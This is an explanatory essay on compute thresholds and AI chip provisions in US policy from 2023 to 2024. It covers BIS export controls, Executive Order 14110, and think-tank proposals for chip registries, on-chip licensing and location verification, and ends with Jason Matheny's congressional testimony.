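# Compute and chip provisions in congressional AI proposals, 2023–2024

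## Training compute, AI chips and the federal rules of 2023

In 2023 and 2024, members of the United States Congress introduced proposals for overseeing advanced artificial intelligence. Several focused on the computing power used to train large AI models and the specialized chips that supply it. Some would have required developers to report, or ask permission, once a model passed a certain amount of computation. Others would have placed duties on companies that sell chips, run data centers or rent out computing time. None became law before the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

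By the end of October 2023, the executive branch already restricted which AI chips companies could export, and the President had ordered reports on the largest models and computing clusters. At least one Senate proposal took its main number from the President's order, so this section first explains the numbers and what they measure.

### What training compute measures

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer runs data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of simple arithmetic operations this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes it from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. The paper's example is the A100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia,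 which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, a single A100 would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, the figure that matters most in what follows. Developers reach it by running tens of thousands of chips at once.

Training compute matters to lawmakers because it is a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. Researchers have found that as training compute increases, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve, a pattern known as scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler favor using compute in regulation but call it only a crude proxy for risk, because each of these relationships is imprecise and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They would use a compute threshold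 as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues against letting compute decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Training compute is a cruder measure of risk than tests of a finished model, but developers can estimate it before the model exists, using the design and the amount of training data. For typical language models, a common approximation is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, with two used to produce the prediction and about four to compute the correction. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data would then need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations. Developers make this calculation anyway because training is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost at about $70 million for a 10^26 run and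 $7 million for a 10^25 run, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore does not affect most startups and universities.

A second way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their theoretical speed, the hours they ran, and the share of that speed they achieved. An outsider such as a cloud company can do this without seeing the model or its data.

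In September 2023 the Congressional Research Service warned in *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, that there was no standard method for measuring training compute and that many developers did not publish their figures. It is also unclear what to include in the total. Fine-tuning a model after the main training run typically takes about 1% as much compute as that run, but post-training improvements of all kinds can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because so many downstream companies fine-tune the same model. They doubt that the exact method matters much, because the compute used in leading runs was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for a model far from the compute threshold, but less so for one just below it.

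### Where a law can act

Several parties handle a chip before the model trained on it is finished, and a law can impose a duty on any of them.

Regulation can start with the sale of AI chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia leads the design of these chips, and most designers depend on two manufacturers, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Regulators enforcing a rule on sales would therefore have few companies to monitor. Such a rule is imprecise, however, because a seller often cannot know what a buyer will train or whether the buyer will pass the chips on.

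The owner of a large computing cluster in a data center can report its location and capacity. Many developers don't own a cluster and rent one through the cloud, chiefly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Cloud providers know who is paying and how much computing each customer uses. A law can require them to identify and vet their customers, as know-your-customer (KYC) rules require of banks.

The remaining duties fall on the developer. A law can impose a duty before or during the training run, or at the model's release. By release, tests can show what the model does, which is much closer to what a regulator wants to know than the size of the computer that trained it. But by then someone could already have stolen the model.

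### The chip export controls

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the oldest federal rule in this area, regulated sales by requiring exporters to get a license before sending certain advanced chips to China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published it in October 2022. The rule covered chips that both exceeded a set arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS included the data-exchange test because large models need thousands of chips working together, and slow links between them leave computing capacity unused.

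Because a chip needed a license only if it met both tests, a company could avoid the requirement by designing a chip that failed one. Within weeks Nvidia was marketing the A800 to Chinese customers. This version of the A100 needed no license because its links had been cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with the newer H100, and the resulting chip, the H800, didn't need a license either.

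The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October and largely in force from 17 November. The new rule dropped the test on link speed, as JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains, and left processing performance as the main criterion. "Total processing performance" is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. The main limit is 4,800. An A100 performing 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,992, so it exceeds the limit even if its links are slowed.

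The rule also used performance density, the same score divided by the chip's area. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the changes as a response to buyers who might combine many small chips to replace a restricted one. A lower tier covered chips scoring from 2,400 up to 4,800, and some from 1,600, if their performance density was high enough. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as saying that chips below the old limits were still useful for training AI with military applications. BIS also extended the license requirement to more countries, with a presumption of refusal for those under American arms embargoes and for companies headquartered in them, and a presumption of approval for most others.

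These controls rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which regulates what leaves the country, so they did not restrict an American company training a model in Texas. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in September 2023 that a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent the use of one from a cloud provider, inside or outside China. In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked for public comment on this problem, including whether a threshold of training compute might help define which rentals were a concern.

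In the same rule, BIS asked whether the hardware itself could enforce some of the restrictions, which otherwise depend on people, such as sellers who check customers and exporters who file applications. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely with one another but could not send data outside the set (or could not receive it) faster than one gigabyte a second. Each chip would hold a secret key in tamper-resistant silicon and use it to authenticate itself to neighboring chips as part of the set. A customer could train small and medium models on such a product but could not join thousands of chips together to train a very large one, and BIS could then exempt the product from the license requirement.

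An on-chip mechanism is a security function of this sort, built into a chip or its firmware to verify or limit where or how the chip is used. One clear advantage over paperwork is that it stays with the chip when someone resells it. It also has to withstand an owner with a laboratory and a motive to break it, and BIS asked specifically for designs that would be hard to circumvent. In October 2023, BIS was only asking for ideas and did not require anyone to build such a chip.

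### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, five days after that rule appeared, President Biden signed an order on artificial intelligence. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers subjects from hiring to health care, and its compute provisions, in section 4.2, concern "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Deciding whether a model fits that description takes judgment and testing, so the order provided numerical thresholds to use until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

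| What triggers a report | Threshold in the order | Who reports | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | The developer | Defense Production Act |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | The developer | Defense Production Act |
| Acquiring, developing or possessing a computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in a single data center, with links of over 100 gigabits a second | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses it | Defense Production Act |
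| A foreign customer training a model in an American cloud | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size above | The cloud provider, under regulations that Commerce was to propose | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

Developers had to report their training plans, who held the trained model's parameters, how they protected those parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Cluster owners had to report their clusters' locations and total computing power. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer (KYC) rules for foreign companies that resell American cloud services. Section 4.2 did not ban any model or require approval before training.

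The choice of statutes partly explains that restraint. The Defense Production Act of 1950 concerns American industry's ability to supply the country's defense. Among other things, it lets the President demand information for studies of industry. When BIS proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), it explained why this power covers AI companies' safety tests. Makers of military equipment and security software are building AI models into their products, so the government needs to know whether those models are reliable and secure, and may ask the companies that develop them. That reasoning supports collecting information, but it would be much harder to use it to justify a licensing system. The cloud provisions relied instead on emergency economic powers, under a national emergency over foreign hacking that a 2015 order had declared.

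BIS began collecting information before it had permanent rules, sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Its September proposal would have turned the survey into quarterly notices covering the six months ahead. The proposal kept the main thresholds but raised the link speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, and defined training to include fine-tuning. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at that point, and that the 10^26 threshold was above the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. The order therefore applied mainly to the next generation of models.

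On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order revoking dozens of his predecessor's actions, including Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register 2025, section 2, item (ggg)). The order's list of revoked actions does not include the chip export controls. A 2026 order returned to some of Executive Order 14110's tasks through voluntary measures that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, stop short of formal licensing.

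### The thresholds in chips and days

A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second could train a reportable model, which takes 10^26 operations, in roughly a month. At its theoretical maximum speed, the cluster would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. No real cluster reaches that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum, a plausible figure for a large training run, the job would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

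Reaching the order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second would take about 101,000 of Nvidia's fastest H100s, each rated at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common precision for training. It would take some 320,000 A100s. The count depends heavily on the precision, which the order does not specify. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would be enough. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high as these, which rely on skipping zeros in the data, a technique called sparsity. BIS addressed that ambiguity in its 2024 proposal, which counts speed "without sparsity" and treats a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it also left the precision open.

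In September 2023, the Congressional Research Service mentioned large private clusters, including a 22,000-chip machine that the startup Inflection AI was building. Even if every chip were an H100, such a machine would have only about a fifth of the reportable capacity. It could still train a model past 10^26 operations in about 133 days at 40% use, and the developer would have to report that model. But the interim test for foreign cloud customers required both a run above 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A foreign company could therefore have trained the same model by renting those 22,000 chips for four and a half months and stayed outside the test, at least until Commerce changed the conditions.

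The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, which a thousand H100s at 40% utilization would pass in about three days. The order gives no reason for the difference, but presumably the threshold is lower because models of genes and proteins are far smaller than chatbots and the worry about them is more specific. A cluster of that size is far below the reporting threshold for clusters, so the government would have had to rely on developers to report these models themselves.

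### From a framework to a law

A president can issue or revoke an executive order with one signature, which is part of the case for putting such rules into statute. Members of Congress can propose rules in several kinds of documents, which differ greatly in force. A framework is a published statement of what a law should contain. It has no legal text, and Congress does not consider it in committee or vote on it. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues issued one in April 2024. Its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), lists an "enacted" date, but the text calls it a proposal and leaves open which of four possible bodies would provide oversight. A bill is legal text that a member introduces in the House or the Senate. It goes to a committee, which may amend it and send it to the full chamber, but most bills get no further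 than committee. A committee report explains a bill the committee has sent on. It can direct an agency to study a question or brief Congress, and agencies usually comply, but the report is not law. A bill becomes law if both chambers pass the same text and the President signs it or lets the time for a veto run out, or if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto.

A bill that has not finished this process when a Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Sponsors often shorten the process by placing the text inside a larger bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, especially the annual defense authorization. The Export Control Reform Act, on which all the chip controls depend, became law that way in August 2018.

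## Think-tank proposals for controlling AI through chips

Once an AI chip left the country, BIS had no reliable way to know who held it. Most hardware proposals that policy researchers published in 2023 and 2024 were meant to solve this problem. Others concerned how a government could check what AI developers, including domestic ones, were training. Both kinds relied on much the same technology, since a chip feature that lets export officials verify something can also let domestic regulators verify it. But the two purposes need different laws, because the Export Control Reform Act does not cover a developer training a model in the United States.

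In December 2021, William Reinsch and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published *Digitizing Export Controls*, a precursor to the export-control proposals. They discussed using software and hardware to track exported goods and restrict access to them.

### Verifying training runs

The earliest of the proposals from 2023 concerned training, not exports. In March of that year Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how governments could gain high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model from the company DeepMind.) The design has three parts:

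1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters from the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove to the inspector which run produced those parameters.
3. Governments monitor the supply chain so that nobody can quietly build up a large stock of untracked chips.

The scheme needs snapshots, training records and a record of the chips. A snapshot on its own is a long list of numbers, and an inspector needs the training records to see where they came from. Neither helps with a data center that the inspector doesn't know exists, so someone also has to keep a record of the chips.

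Shavit wanted to leave consumer devices alone and keep developers' models, data and training settings confidential. Confidentiality makes the second part hard, because the developer has to prove what happened in a training run without handing over everything that went into it. This part depends on a new variant of a cryptographic problem called proof of learning, and Shavit presented the design as a series of narrow technical challenges still to be solved. A government could start the third part, keeping track of chips, without waiting for any new cryptography.

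### A registry of exported chips

By the summer of 2023, journalists were reporting that restricted chips had reached China. *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cited reports that 40,000 to 50,000 of these chips were already in the country. It also described blacklisted institutions, including China's top nuclear weapons laboratory, getting access to chips through smuggling and cloud rental.

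Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald gave a much lower estimate of current smuggling in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, published on 24 October 2023, the day before BIS published its revised chip rule. Their best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter China that year. Their figure is a year's flow and the earlier one is a stock, so the two don't strictly conflict, but nobody had good data. For a determined smuggling effort in later years, they estimated thousands to tens of thousands of chips annually, with simulation results ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands.

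Their main recommendation was that BIS should pilot a registry of exported AI chips, together with random inspections. IAPS's *AI chip smuggling into China*, a longer report that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had published earlier that month, also recommended a registry. In the CNAS version it works like this:

1. BIS records an identifier and an owner for each exported chip. Owners must report when they resell, lose or destroy one.
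2. Every two weeks BIS picks identifiers at random and tells the owners to submit those chips for inspection at short notice.
3. The owner mails the chip to one of about 30 American commercial offices abroad. The deadline is short enough that a smuggler would struggle to get a chip back from China in time without anyone noticing.
4. Staff check the identifier, look for signs of tampering and confirm where the package came from. They return the chip within a day or two.
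5. If a chip fails the inspection or never arrives, BIS can investigate its owners, visit their premises or temporarily block further purchases.

The inspectors do not need to find every smuggled chip. Suppose smugglers have taken N chips out of a worldwide stock of S. One random pick then misses them with probability 1 − N/S, and n picks all miss with probability (1 − N/S)^n. To have confidence p of catching at least one, BIS needs

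n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

If 10,000 of one million chips were smuggled, finding at least one of them with 90% confidence would take 229 inspections. Doing this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, which Fist and Grunewald round to one in every 2,000 chips.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 10,000. The paper's stated ideal is that smugglers get no more than tens or hundreds of chips into China each year. With 100 in place of 10,000, the formula calls for about 23,000 inspections every six months, or 46,000 a year, well above the 30,000 that even the full-scale program could handle. Random sampling could therefore give BIS reasonable assurance that nobody had smuggled enough chips for a large training cluster, but it could not confirm that smuggling had fallen to the ideal level. BIS could improve the odds by inspecting risky buyers more often than trusted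 ones.

The paper estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million and the full program about $11 million a year. Nearly all of the larger sum pays for staff, so going from 500 inspections to 5,000 would add less than $1 million. The paper also argued that inspections would cause little disruption, because data centers already replace an estimated 13 to 100 failed chips a year for every 2,000 they hold, while the program would call in only one. BIS could keep a reserve of replacement chips for smaller customers and exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer.

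Very little of this required action by Congress. BIS could collect the data by adding a reporting requirement to licenses it would normally grant, and the paper favored measures that needed no new appropriation. It also suggested that Commerce make high-volume exporters screen customers more carefully, for instance by visiting buyers' sites and contractually requiring buyers to get a BIS license before reselling. It asked Congress for about $57 million a year in extra funding for BIS, starting in fiscal year 2025. The full registry and inspections would take $10–12 million of that, and most of the rest would modernize the agency's enforcement.

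The registry covered only exported chips. A bill requiring records of every large chip sale inside the United States would use the same method for a purpose outside the original proposal.

### A license that the chip must renew

An inspection can reveal that a chip is missing, but the chip may already be in use in China by then. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published on 8 January 2024, proposed putting a "security module" in every high-end data-center AI chip. This small protected circuit would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, the chip had a current operating license.

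Other authors call this offline licensing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives a later and more detailed account of the exchange, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number that it will use only once, and its owner passes that number to an authorizer, such as the manufacturer or a regulator.
2. The authorizer decides whether this chip may go on running. It might first check that the chip is in the country named on its export license.
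3. If the answer is yes, the authorizer uses a secret key to produce a license that fits that one number. The owner can't reuse an old license or copy one from another chip.
4. The chip checks the license and runs until it expires, either after a set time or after a set number of operations.
5. If no new license arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

The chip stops working unless its license is renewed, because nobody can count on reaching it with an "off" signal. A smuggled chip may be in an unknown building, shielded and disconnected from the internet. An expiring license works even there, since the authorizer only has to withhold a renewal. The chip doesn't need a connection to be renewed, because the owner can carry the request out and bring the license back in.

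A determined owner will instead attack the circuit that checks the license. The 2025 design counters this by spreading thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which independently withholds essential functions. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* acknowledged this weakness in 2024. It said that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, which companies used to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones or to check that servers were running approved software. But commercial versions generally do not protect against a well-funded attacker who can work on the chip in a laboratory. Aarne, Fist and Withers thought that leading firms could close this gap in 18 months to four years.

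In the meantime, they suggested a staged approach. Exporters could begin with firmware updates that tied an early form of operating license to the export license, as an extra precaution on shipments already planned for risky destinations. Manufacturers could then make chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open one left permanent marks. Tamper evidence would be enough where inspectors could occasionally visit, which is one reason the authors also wanted a way to track who owned the chips. Later generations of chips would be fully tamper-proof, making visits less necessary.

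James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (April 2024) was more optimistic about the firmware stage. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support a minimal version within a year if they had certain security features, which he described as relatively common. This doesn't contradict the longer CNAS timetable, which is for hardened chips. Protection against physical attack proved slower to develop, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, May 2025) still treated it as an open challenge.

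Privacy was the other obvious objection. A government-approved security circuit recalls the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that let officials read private data. According to the CNAS report, its proposed mechanisms needed neither back doors nor secret monitoring. The user would make a claim, for example about the amount of computation in a training run, and a protected area of the chip would confirm it without revealing the model or the data.

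Offline licensing addresses the worry about spying better than the worry about control. CNAS's follow-up paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024), says that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down remotely at will, and suggests that several parties, both companies and governments, might have to agree before a license could be issued. A cloud company's machines would still stop if its license expired without being renewed, and the license term determines how much warning the company gets. Requiring more parties to agree makes an abusive condition harder to impose, but it also gives each party a chance to hold up a renewal.

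The January paper presented export enforcement as the near-term use and addressed its recommendations to the executive branch. It recommended an executive order creating a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. It also recommended that Commerce offer chip firms "advance export market commitments", or promises of future access to foreign markets if the firms built in specified security features. These commitments would give a firm that had lost sales in China a reason to pay for the research itself.

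The same license could also enforce rules on developers. In the Wired article *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Knight (2024) reported Fist's suggestion that a protocol could let a developer deploy a model only if it had scored high enough on a particular evaluation, such as one for safety. The chip would then be enforcing a domestic licensing system with the same hardware.

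### Limiting how many chips can work together

On 18 January 2024, ten days after the CNAS report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the government, published a working paper on "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms". Its subtitle refers to technical ways to exempt chips from the export classifications that cover AI hardware. BIS had requested ideas on this subject in October 2023. According to CNAS, the RAND paper covered offline licensing and a second mechanism called a "fixed set".

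A fixed set is close to the example BIS gave in that request, a limited group of chips with fast links to one another and slow links to everything else. The 2024 follow-up from CNAS describes two ways of building one. Each device can hold an updatable list of approved partners, check the identifier of any device that connects, and block or slow the connection if the identifier is not on the list. Alternatively, the devices can count how many of them share the high-speed network and reduce their own performance when the count exceeds a limit.

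The fixed set overlaps with BIS's example, so its appearance in a congressional proposal would be weak evidence of think-tank influence. A staff member could have taken it from the BIS rule without reading any think-tank report.

The mechanism also depends on the assumption that large training runs will keep needing fast links among thousands of chips. The CNAS paper proposed letting the exporter update the limits after sale, so that the rule could adapt as training methods changed.

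### Proposals for overseeing training

Think-tank work on domestic oversight was less tied to a single device. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 14 February 2024) discussed computing power as a subject for AI governance in general. Five of its 19 authors had posts at OpenAI, and others were at the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, so people inside a leading developer were working on compute governance alongside outside researchers.

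CNAS later cited that paper, along with Executive Order 14110, in its discussion of metering. A meter on the chip would record data such as arithmetic operations, elapsed time, power use and the movement of data to memory. A cloud provider or regulator could use those readings to tell whether a customer was running a large training run and whether it had passed a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations. If the meter resisted tampering, the developer could prove the total number of operations without disclosing the model. Nvidia's chips already contain counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and link use, so what they lack is mainly a guarantee that nobody has altered the readings.

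Metering would help with one problem the Congressional Research Service had raised, the lack of a standard way to measure training compute, but it would not settle which operations to count. A developer that trains a model in several stages, or at several data centers, would still need a legal definition of what counts as a single training run.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in 2024. A model bill is a draft statute written by people outside Congress, which a member can introduce as it stands or borrow clauses from. It includes the definitions, duties and penalties that congressional staff would otherwise have to write to turn a mechanism proposed in a report into law.

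*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, took up the wider problem that Shavit had started with. It argued that governments can impose safety rules on AI effectively only if they can be sure that no credible effort to flout those rules would succeed. The memo proposed flexible compliance checks on the chip, which could support both international agreements and national rules, and expressed hope for prototypes by the end of 2025. In the 118th Congress, the idea could support legislation for a research program but hardly a mandate.

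### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Location verification was closer to use. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described it in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published on 6 May 2024. They rejected the obvious solution, satellite positioning, because someone can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment, and the real signal may not reach the inside of a data center. Methods that rely on nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi have similar security problems and usually require an added antenna. The authors preferred to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

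1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and stops the clock.
4. From the elapsed time, the server calculates the farthest the chip could possibly be.

The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* calculates a chip's maximum distance from a landmark using the speed of light in optical fiber, about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark in Australia is 4,000 kilometers from the nearest point in China, a message to China and back takes at least 40 milliseconds. A chip sold to Indonesia that answers in 35 milliseconds can be at most 3,500 kilometers from the landmark, so it cannot be in China.

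An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look closer is much harder. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided the distance is calculated using the right maximum signal speed. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the chip may be in the right place on a congested network. IAPS warns that a capable adversary could use dark fiber, which is cable with no other traffic on it, to return replies faster than a system calibrated on ordinary connections allows for. The cautious alternative is to assume the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Under that assumption, the 35-millisecond reply allows a distance of up to 5,250 kilometers and no longer rules out China. To rule it out, the chip would have to reply within about 26 milliseconds.

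The method is accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers. That suits checking whether a chip is outside a prohibited country, a feature the authors thought was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Finding a chip's actual position was a harder problem, with several unresolved issues. Even the simpler check depends heavily on geography. If a landmark is 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, a valid reply has to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds, and normal network delays can easily use that up. The landmarks therefore need to be close to the chips, and the forum post points out that this means running trusted servers in the places where smuggling is a concern.

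Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That looks low for a broad network. A later Transformer article, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. That is still small compared with the value of the chips.

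Physical access is the main weakness here as well. If an owner extracts a chip's secret key, another machine near the landmark can answer for the chip while it runs in China. In the 2026 paper *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

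Brass and Aarne wrote that the mechanism would not allow invasive monitoring by one side. Owners would state a chip's approximate location, and the system would let them prove it. That fairly describes the basic exchange, but the same report discusses chips that stop working when they can't verify their location, and owners of such chips would have little choice about stating it. The report also suggests that regulators could use location data to spot large groups of chips in one area, so a tool meant to stop smuggling would also help find domestic training clusters. It mentions the executive order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second in this context.

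### The proposals at the end of the 118th Congress

CNAS published its follow-up paper on supply chains, by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, a former senior aide to Senator Michael Bennet, on 11 December 2024. They sorted the mechanisms by readiness, recommending that policymakers look for those they could implement immediately, such as checking which country a chip was in, and fund research on the ones with higher stakes. They warned that rushed versions could force a choice between security and usability. They declined to strongly advocate any particular design and acknowledged that some of the mechanisms they favored might prove ineffective or counterproductive.

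Their proposal for export licenses was more specific. Commerce could keep its presumption of approval for sales to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates when the chips had secure location verification, and presume denial when they didn't. Chip firms would then have a commercial reason to add the feature, and BIS would learn which countries and buyers were passing chips on to China. The remaining recommendations were for research funding and NIST technical standards.

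The same few people wrote much of this literature. Fist was an author of three of the CNAS papers, Aarne worked on both *Secure, Governable Chips* and the IAPS location study, and Grunewald was at IAPS when he wrote for CNAS. The December paper acknowledges comments from Kulp, Heim, Aarne and Grunewald. A bill clause that resembles one of these reports will often resemble several, so resemblance alone can't show which one a congressional office used, or whether it used any.

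The December paper came out 23 days before the 118th Congress ended, too late to have shaped the proposals of the previous two years. Its endnotes already cite a Senate Appropriations Committee request for a Commerce Department report about on-chip mechanisms.

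## The hearings of 2023

In Senate testimony in April 2023, Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, proposed building controls into AI chips, almost nine months before CNAS published its design for a chip that needs a license to run. Matheny had earlier led the intelligence community's research agency and worked on technology policy in the White House. He testified to four congressional committees between February and June. He gave no advice on hardware in his first appearance, but by the third he was making fairly detailed proposals.

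### Matheny's proposals, February to April

On 28 February, in *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023), Matheny presented AI as a subject American intelligence agencies knew too little about. He wanted them to collect more on foreign organizations working on AI and synthetic biology, bring in cleared scientists from industry, and share what they learned with allies. None of his six recommendations concerned controls on chips or training compute.

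Eight days later, Matheny gave the Senate Homeland Security committee a list of eight actions in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). One was to treat high-performance AI hardware as critical infrastructure, because it could be stolen or subverted. He said the government should therefore consider requirements for tracking where this hardware goes and "what it is being used for". A sales record can show where a chip went, but finding out what it is doing requires help from its owner, a cloud provider or the chip itself, and Matheny did not say which he had in mind. Shavit's scheme for monitoring training runs appeared the same month.

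On 19 April, Matheny (2023) made two proposals involving controls inside chips in *Artificial Intelligence*, his written testimony to the cybersecurity subcommittee of Senate Armed Services. He first recommended that the United States keep strong export controls on leading-edge AI chips and the machines that make them, while licensing benign uses of chips "that can be remotely throttled if need be". He also asked the government to invest in research on "microelectronic controls embedded in AI chips" that would stop anyone from building a large model without security safeguards, which he listed among the "moon shots" for AI security.

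These seem to be the first proposals for on-chip mechanisms at the AI hearings of the 118th Congress, though a witness at a hearing on another subject could have proposed one earlier. Matheny gave no design for either. Remote throttling as he described it would need a way to send instructions to the chip, a difficulty that expiring licenses later avoided. The research proposal had a broader purpose. It concerned the development of large models in general, so it would apply to a company in California as well as to a smuggler.

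His reason for both was the risk of theft and misuse. He told the senators he worried most about new cyber and biological weapons with no reliable defense. He thought these weapons would most likely come from a model stolen from the United States or built with American chips and chipmaking equipment.

### Reporting, customer checks and licensing

Matheny also recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies in the United States report the development or distribution of large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His example thresholds were 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters. Executive Order 14110 used the same statute for a similar purpose six months later.

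Matheny did not define "bit operation," which is a smaller unit than the operations counted in the order. If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16, as in BIS's measure of chip performance, then 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, somewhat below the order's threshold of 10^26.

Under the three thresholds, a company might have had to report its computers or its model without coming near a reportable training run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to finish a training run that met the training threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens would use about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of that threshold. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters. Matheny offered the numbers only as examples, but a law that used them would have covered many more organizations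 than the order did.

He proposed adding a know-your-customer (KYC) rule to the Defense Department's contracts with cloud companies. A provider would have to vet every customer before that customer trained a large model, including customers with no connection to the military. He told Senator Eric Schmitt that federal contracts already carried similar conditions for other purposes. Neither measure required Congress to pass a new regulatory statute, because the department writes its own contracts and the Defense Production Act was already law. The contract rule would not have covered cloud companies that did no business with the department.

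In the discussion that followed, the subcommittee's chairman, Joe Manchin, asked what Congress could learn from its failure to set rules for the early internet (Senate Committee on Armed Services, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Matheny answered, four weeks before OpenAI's chief executive drew wide press coverage to licensing, that the country needed "a licensing regime" covering the models companies build, the compute they use and the trained models they release. He said the government should be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability cannot be shared freely around the world and need certain guarantees of security before deployment.

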